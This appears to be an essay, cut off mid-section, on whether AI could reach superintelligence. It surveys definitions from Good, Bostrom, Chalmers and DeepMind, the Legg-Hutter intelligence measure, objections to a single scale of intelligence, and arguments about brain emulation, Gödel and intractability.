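# Whether AI could reach superintelligence, and what would remain distinctive about human intelligence

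## What superintelligence means and how the argument for it is built

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than people at virtually all intellectual tasks, such as proving a theorem or negotiating a contract. Researchers distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. Definitions of superintelligence differ on how far it must surpass people, and which people it must surpass.

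The idea of superintelligence dates from the 1960s and raises two questions: whether machines could come to outperform people at every intellectual task, and what would still set human intelligence apart if they did. For decades, people discussed it mainly in popular books and internet forums. The philosopher David Chalmers thought this was a shame, and in *The Singularity* (2010) he urged academics to take the argument seriously. In November 2026, Google DeepMind research scientist Genewein described the subject in *What comes after AGI?* (2026) as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

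The systems that brought about this change are mostly large language models. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. Then the models attempt tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Refinement after the initial training accounts for a growing part of recent gains, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. Developers also connect the models to tools and let them work as agents, which write and run code, search the web and work through tasks with many steps without a person directing each one. The resulting abilities are far above people's on some tasks and below them on others, which makes the definitions harder to apply than they look.

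### The definitions, and how the bar moves

The statistician I. J. Good was the first to set out the idea carefully. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better at it than its makers were. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people ever need to make.

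A generation later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened "all" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people in nearly every field. He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he argues that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a 2014 book quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom kept nearly the same definition and used the term "domain-specific superintelligence" for systems that vastly exceed people in only one area.

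Chalmers distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what others call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Speed alone does not count, so a system that thinks like an average person but a thousand times faster is not AI+. He also keeps the human standard at its present level and counts people with computing implants in their brains as artificial, so that enhanced people do not raise the standard AI has to exceed.

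*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group, gives the most demanding definition. It places AGI at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. That is about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of people could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

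So the organisations that Bostrom refused to count as superintelligent are now the standard an AI has to exceed. The AI may be a collective too. Millions of copies of a human-level system would qualify as superintelligent under the DeepMind definition if together they outperformed the experts, even if no single copy could outthink a clever person.

Applied to a few imaginary systems, the definitions give these verdicts:

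| System | Good | Bostrom | Chalmers | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats everyone at one game and can do nothing else | No | No | No | No |
| Matches a typical person on most intellectual tasks | No | No | AI | AGI |
| Slightly outthinks the cleverest person | No | No | AI+ | Above AGI, short of ASI |
| Far outthinks every individual in every field, but loses to a large organisation of experts | Yes | Yes | AI+, or AI++ if the gap is wide enough | Short of ASI |
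| Beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts in every field, and faster | Yes | Yes | AI+, very likely AI++ | ASI |

AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, belongs in the top row. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude both AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

*The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks count or how to add them up. This is a serious problem for AGI, since a system near the middle of the human range passes or fails depending on whom one compares it with. It is less serious for superintelligence, because a system that beats ten thousand experts in virtually every field also beats the typical person, however one picks that person. The choice of tasks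 remains a difficulty for both.

Recent claims about AGI show how much depends on its definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man named a definition or a test. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Neither side is obviously misreading the evidence, because the term has no single meaning. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it has drifted from its technical origins, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as a family of related concepts. One definition uses a psychological model of human abilities to score AI systems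 across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

### Three premises and a qualification

A definition cannot show that anything will ever meet it. For that there has to be an argument, and the clearest statement of one is still the version in which Chalmers broke Good's reasoning into steps:

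1. *Equivalence.* There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. *Extension.* If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Both are deliberately more cautious than enthusiasts' predictions at the time.

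The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise fails. Chalmers supports equivalence by arguing that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would behave as the brain does, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. For extension, he relies on how technology usually develops: the makers of a human-level system can probably improve the method that produced it, as they improve nearly every program. Copying brains is an exception, because a more faithful copy is not more intelligent. Amplification is Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better successor. It assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in that part of the argument.

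Even without the amplification premise, the equivalence and extension premises yield AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. That result already makes the question about human distinctiveness pressing. Genewein and colleagues list Good's loop as one of four proposed routes from AGI to ASI, along with larger models, new kinds of algorithm and large groups of cooperating AI agents.

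Chalmers defined "defeaters" narrowly so that "absent defeaters" would not reduce his claim to saying that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that wrecked the world's technology, a ban on the research, a general loss of interest, or an AI+ that declined to build its successor. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not be a defeater, because the capacity to go further would never have existed and one of the argument's premises would be false. Chalmers admitted that some cases, such as a lasting shortage of energy, could be classified either way. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves might choose not to go on.

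### Could, will and when

The qualification separates three claims that people often conflate in public debate. The claim that machines *could* outperform people at everything is about what physics, computation and human ingenuity allow. The claim that they *will* is also a prediction about what people choose to do and what accidents befall them, and a claim about *when* adds a timetable. Different evidence bears on each claim. For example, an effective worldwide ban on building more capable AI would make it much less likely that machines will outperform people, but would not change whether they could. Defining the terms clearly does not turn "could" into "will" either. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, but adds that sorting out the terms is not enough to establish an inevitable trajectory.

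Predictions of when superintelligence will arrive have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that an intelligence explosion would occur by 2021. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, which has not yet ended.

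Missed dates do not refute the claim that AI could reach superintelligence, but they are relevant to it. Chalmers says that many of the failed predictions were reasonable when people made them, and that their failure should lower confidence in the next ones. His own forecast is a reason to be cautious about predictions of slow progress too. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. Barely half of those three decades had passed when Huang and Brockman made their announcements.

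### Performance without consciousness

Every definition above concerns what a system can do. Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences and whether it would run on a digital computer or cultured brain tissue. AGI researchers also focus on capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Morris does not require an AGI to be conscious or sentient, because the group judges a system by the tasks it accomplishes, not by how it accomplishes them. Genewein and colleagues draw on the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages a system's performance across tasks.

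Chalmers makes the restriction explicit by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour, understood as a system's physical outputs. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but because of the stipulation, his argument does not depend on winning that dispute. A machine that produced superintelligent science and strategy would transform the world whether or not it was conscious, and whether or not we called it truly intelligent. However, the conclusion, even if correct, does not establish whether such a machine would understand or feel anything.

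Consciousness could still affect performance even if a definition of superintelligence leaves it out. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. On this view, current models can only recombine concepts that people have already formed, though with superhuman speed and memory. If Lerchner is right, a lack of experience would eventually limit AI systems' results, and performance tests could detect that limit. Genewein and colleagues treat the hypothesis as open, and add that groups of AI systems might reach superintelligence even if it holds for each member.

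### What could still be distinctive

If machines outperformed people at every intellectual task, anything still distinctive about people would have to be something other than performance. There are three main candidates.

One difference is origin, since human intelligence evolved without a designer, whereas people make AI systems. This sets people apart from AI but not from other animals. The intelligence of apes, crows and octopuses also evolved, so human intelligence is not the only known intelligence that no other intelligence created. No improvement in AI could change the difference in origin between people and AI, but whether that difference gives people any special standing is a separate question.

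An AI system can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and its operators can pause it or copy it along with everything it has learned, whereas a human mind develops only once, in one body. Because of these differences, an AI and a person might reach the same answers by thinking in quite different ways.

The last candidate is social role. People make decisions on one another's behalf and take responsibility for those decisions, and they often care who did a thing as well as how well it was done. Genewein and colleagues touch on this when they consider a stricter "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence. Under this definition, a system working alone would do as well as the same system with a large group of people helping it. They decline to use the definition, partly because its name is misleading. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still have to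 direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

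## Whether humans and machines can be ranked on one scale of intelligence

Chalmers's argument, which moves from human-level AI to AI+ and then AI++, seems to presuppose a scale that can rank both people and machines. Human intelligence tests do not provide one. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models beat the average person on IQ tests, but this does not establish that the models match people in general. Skill at such puzzles may go together with wider abilities in people but need not do so in machines. A common scale would have to be based on something less tied to human beings.

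### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known attempt at a single scale is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing keys. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A good learner would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this form.

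They define the intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
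- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

The score $\Upsilon$ is therefore a sum of expected rewards in which simpler environments count for more. The environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because intelligent reasoners prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

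For simple agents the resulting order looks sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards scores higher. It is unclear where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

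Nobody can settle the matter by calculating the scores. Finding $K$ for an environment requires knowing whether any shorter program produces the same description. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can determine which will stop. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the score is incomputable. Legg and Hutter offered the score as a definition rather than a test, and suggested estimating it from a sample of randomly generated environments.

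The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and assigns simpler ones higher probabilities, in proportion to the weights $2^{-K}$. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. An agent's score is its expected reward under those same weights, so no agent can score higher than AIXI, which maximises exactly this quantity. Genewein and colleagues point out that another agent can still beat AIXI in a particular environment, because AIXI is best only on the weighted average. AIXI also depends on $K$, so nobody can build it, and real machines can only approximate it from below.

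### How much depends on the weights

The formula puts people and machines on one scale, but using a different reference machine changes the weights and can change the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that without such a restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large.

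One of Leike and Hutter's constructions starts with the first action AIXI chooses under its usual weights. It uses an environment in which this action brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and the remaining 1% is spread as before, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Other weights can bring an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score. These weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the reference machines behind such results unnatural, but they found no satisfactory account of what would make a reference machine natural.

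*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different problem. An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's scale depends almost entirely on how it does in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter showed that a universal scale of intelligence is possible, but not that there is only one or that it measures what people care about.

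### Objections to a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the point about weights without the mathematics. They accept nearly the same informal definition of intelligence as Legg and Hutter, but argue that there are very many possible goals and environments and that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is equally plausible. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people, sometimes within a single field. So one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people lack it.

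Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He argues that if intelligence had a single dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, but no evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

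Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even people do not have general intelligence. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that beat him are not hard to write. They think people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues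 are describing what it does with the resources it has.

Like Kelly, Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to trade-offs. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem is a good reason to expect specialised machines to beat general ones with the same resources. It is a much weaker reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines, because people face the same trade-offs and a machine can have far more computing power and data. Goldfeder and colleagues do not expect people to stay ahead. The goal they propose, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is close to superintelligence, because it means an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do things people cannot.

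The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, and the standard shifts with the context, as it does when we call someone emotionally intelligent. On this view, intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover and build into a computer. Crane concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence, but this does not follow. Bostrom defines superintelligence by whether a system does much better than the best people in practically every field, and a system could do so even if "intelligent" were only an evaluative word.

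### A long scale with people close together

Yudkowsky's picture is the opposite of Kelly's. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he wrote that people in everyday life imagine a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and then continues far to the right. He argues that all human brains have the same parts, so Einstein's brain differed from the village idiot's by minor adjustments at most, while human and chimpanzee brains differ far more in design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed, telling him that Einstein should be much further to the right.

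The anatomy supports only part of the picture. Similar brains can perform very differently, as Einstein's physics suggests, so similar anatomy does not show that people are close in ability. It also does not show that everything beyond people lies in one direction. But the main point of the picture does not depend on the line. People occupy a small region among possible minds, and there may be a great deal of room outside it. Kelly agrees on this point, placing human intelligence in a corner of the space of possible intelligences and expecting AI to spread into other parts of it.

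### When the weights decide the order

A small example shows when the lack of a common scale matters. Suppose a person and an AI take tests on three tasks.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI | 95 | 99 | 40 | 78 | 51.4 |

With equal weights, the AI leads by 8 points. If task C counts for 80% of the total, the person leads by almost 19. If tasks A and B share the remaining weight equally, the person overtakes the AI when task C counts for more than about 47%. The scores don't determine which weights are right, so we can't say which of the two is more intelligent without first choosing the weights.

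Now suppose the AI improves from 40 to 75 on task C. It then leads by 35, 19 and 5 points, and any weighted average of those leads is at least 5, so no choice of weights can put the person back in front. This holds even if the three tests have no common unit, because the AI is ahead on all of them.

The improved AI is still uneven, scoring 75 on its worst task and 99 on its best. This matters for Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures. Different architectures are a good reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but even a machine's weakest ability could be stronger than the same ability in people.

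### What the argument for superintelligence needs

The claim that machines could outperform people at every intellectual task does not require a single scale of intelligence. CITP Blog's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies to Kelly that even if he is right on every point, a superintelligence could exist, because it only has to outperform us. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score as theoretical background but define superintelligence by performance on virtually all tasks of human interest.

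The restriction to human interest is necessary because, as Leike and Hutter proved, no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. One can always construct an environment that rewards the seemingly worse agent and punishes the other. Somebody still has to decide which tasks count, but not how much each one counts. The word "virtually" also leaves a gap, since anyone who cared almost exclusively about the few exceptions could still rank people first.

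Other parts of the argument do need quantities. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, which sets the bar for AI++, makes sense only if one can compare distances in intelligence. Claims of exponential growth also need a scale. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, if intelligences have no linear order, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. But Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, could run on one ability, the design of AI systems, which researchers can try to measure without settling what intelligence is in general. The objections to a single scale therefore weaken claims about how far and how fast machines will pull ahead more than they weaken the claim that machines could pull ahead.

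Some arguments about superintelligence don't require AI to be better than people at every task. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, yet they have no say over what people do with their woods. But any task that people still do better matters to the question of what would remain distinctive about human intelligence.

### Ability profiles

A single score can hide differences between abilities, so an alternative is to report each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports both an overall score and separate scores for ten domains, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points for visual processing and none for storing new long-term memories.

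GPT-5's total of 57% depends on weighting the ten domains equally. If long-term memory storage counted for half and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the same results would give a total of about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

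*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes profiles that compare AI systems directly with people across ten "faculties". These include perception, learning, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI, under the same conditions and with the same tools. For each faculty, the profile would give the percentage of these people whom the system outperforms.

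Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems: one that falls below the median person on some faculties, one that is above the median on all ten, and one that beats everybody in the sample on all ten. The third would rank above everyone tested however the faculties were weighted. It would not necessarily be superintelligent, because a sample of ordinary adults is unlikely to include the best mathematician or the best negotiator. Percentiles also cannot show how far ahead a system is once it has passed everyone in the sample.

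Profiles reduce the weighting problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to combine many tasks into one score for reasoning or memory, and Burnell and colleagues say there are many ways to do this. A system could lead on every faculty and still lose to people on particular tasks within one. When they published the framework, there were also large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The faculties come from research on people, so a profile could miss abilities that machines have and people lack. This matters less for deciding whether machines have overtaken people, because that requires checking only the abilities people have.

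## Whether a machine could do everything a human brain does

To outperform people at every intellectual task, a machine would have to match every human ability those tasks require. The main argument that a machine could in principle do this starts from the fact that the brain, which already has all these abilities, is a physical object.

### The argument from brain emulation

In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued briefly that a machine could do everything a human brain does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called the brain a biological computer and asked "why can't the digital computer, a digital brain, do the same things?" If "biological computer" means only that the brain processes information, few people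 would disagree, but the brain might do so in ways that no digital computer can copy. If the term also means that a digital computer can do what the brain does, Sutskever has assumed his conclusion.

Chalmers spells out the steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI, before long.

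A "machine" here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be one, and Chalmers sees no sign that the brain is an exception. To "emulate" the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. An emulation of a particular woman would have to talk and reason as she might, but would not have to predict what she will actually say. Chalmers thinks this is achievable because computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and a close enough simulation of all the processes in a machine is an emulation of it. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so he needs little further argument to conclude that an emulated brain would be AI.

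One objection denies that the brain is a machine. A dualist might hold that the mind has a non-physical part that affects what the brain does and that nobody can copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

One can also accept that the brain is a machine but doubt that anyone will manage to emulate it. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers offered what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. He thought scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. The argument has little to do with current AI, since it would still hold if emulation took three centuries.

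### The Church-Turing thesis and what physics has to add

The Church-Turing thesis is about what can be calculated by a step-by-step procedure. It is narrower than the claim that a computer can do whatever a brain does, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately gave exact definitions of this kind of calculation. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. The two definitions cover the same functions. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a definite procedure with pencil, paper and unlimited time. Nobody can prove this, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea, but other attempts to define it exactly have led to the same functions.

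This leaves open whether some procedure could reproduce everything that happens in a brain. The emulation argument needs a claim closer to what philosophers call the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute the behaviour of any physical system to any desired accuracy. A discovery about nature could refute that thesis. If a physicist found a natural process that reliably showed which programs eventually stop, and so solved the halting problem, the physical thesis would be false. The original Church-Turing thesis would survive, because nobody would be getting the answer by following a procedure.

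No one has found a physical process that no computer could simulate. Chaos and chance do little to weaken the case that a machine could do everything a brain does. Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a simulated brain would soon drift away from the original. But the original would also have drifted if the room had been slightly warmer, and it would still have been the same sort of thinker. If brains depend on true randomness, engineers can connect a computer to a random physical source. The argument also doesn't require that computers can simulate every physical process, only that they can simulate brains at the level of detail that affects behaviour.

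Neither thesis limits the time or other resources a computation may use. A task is computable if some procedure would eventually finish it, even if that took billions of years.

### Gödel's theorem and the consistency of human reasoning

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in his books. Both relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, usually called *G*, that is true but that the system cannot prove.

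Lucas's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am a machine. Then the mathematics I can prove is what some formal system *F* can prove.
2. If *F* is consistent, *F* cannot prove its own *G*.
3. I can see that *G* is true.
4. So I can do something that *F* cannot, and I am not that machine.

The mistake is claiming to see that *G* is true. I can see only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that conditional too. To remove the "if", I would have to know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent *F* cannot prove its own consistency. So I can do something the machine cannot only if I can know that my own reasoning is consistent, and Lucas gave no good reason to think that anyone can. A formal system that captured all of a person's mathematical reasoning would be far too complicated to check by inspection. Even careful experts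 misjudge consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the consistency objection in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared.

Penrose later tried to avoid the problem. He assumed that we know our methods of proof are sound, and derived a contradiction from the further assumption that we are machines. Chalmers, who thinks that all such arguments fail, replied in 1995 that the assumption of known soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, Penrose's contradiction is no evidence against our being machines.

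The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord has argued that ordinary computers could never reach the human level if, as Lucas and Penrose claim, human thought goes beyond what Turing machines can do. Chalmers answers that if people are natural systems, any non-computable processes behind their intelligence are also part of nature, and engineers might be able to use them. Penrose thinks that the brain is a mechanical system that depends on special quantum processes. His view would rule out emulating a brain on an ordinary computer, but not building a different kind of machine that used the same processes.

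### Skill, context and understanding

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption, then common in AI research, that intelligence consists of applying rules to symbols that stand for facts. He argued that an experienced driver responds to the whole situation rather than consulting rules. Rules also need interpreting. "Keep a safe distance" means different things on ice, in a funeral procession and when the driver is being chased. Adding rules to interpret the first one does not help, because they need interpreting too.

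Dreyfus had a good case against the programs of his day, but his argument was aimed at only one way of building AI. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols and rules, as a network of simple connected units does. Engineers can build such networks, and today's language models are examples. Training adjusts the numerical strengths of their connections to improve their predictions, without anyone writing rules for how to interpret a word in context.

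Fodor, whose work is close to Dreyfus's on this point, stressed how hard it is to work out which of the many things a person knows are relevant to the matter at hand. In its general form, this "frame problem" is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. But Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. A machine could therefore match people without always solving it exactly.

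Other critics emphasise that people have bodies and grow up in a culture. Chalmers accepts that both may be essential to intelligence. He answers that an AI can have a robot body and live among other intelligent beings, or that an emulation can include a simulated body and surroundings, though this would take more computing power.

Searle's and Block's arguments are about whether a machine would have a mind, not about what it could do. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and looks each one up. Both examples assume a system that performs as well as a person, so they give no reason to think that machines must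 perform worse.

### The claim that learning a human-like mind is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues raise a more recent objection. They accept for the sake of argument that the mind is a form of computation, and that some program could therefore behave as people do. But they argue that nobody could find such a program by learning from data, because the search is intractable.

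A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. If each extra bit in the description of a situation doubles the work, a 10-bit description takes about a thousand steps. A 100-bit description, about a dozen typed characters, takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish. Real situations take far more than a dozen characters to describe.

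The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

$$P(A) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{N} + \epsilon(n)$$

- $P(A)$ is the probability that the program, $A$, does something a person might do when it faces a situation picked at random from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each situation takes up to $n$ bits to describe.
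- $N$ is the number of possible behaviours.
- $k$ is the number of those behaviours that a person might show in any one situation. The fraction $k/N$ is therefore the success rate of random guessing.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

The program only has to do slightly better than guessing, which is a very low standard. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The engineer also has error-free data, can use any present or future learning method, and does not have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real engineers face a task at least as hard as this one.

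Their proof connects the task to a puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance, that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The puzzle supplies samples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. It comes with a guarantee that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The proof then goes as follows:

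1. Suppose that a fast method *M* could do what the engineer's task requires.
2. Give *M* the samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run *M* many times and test the programs it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

*M* would then solve the puzzle quickly. No method can do that, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human-like until someone tests them rigorously.

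#### What the proof assumes about the data

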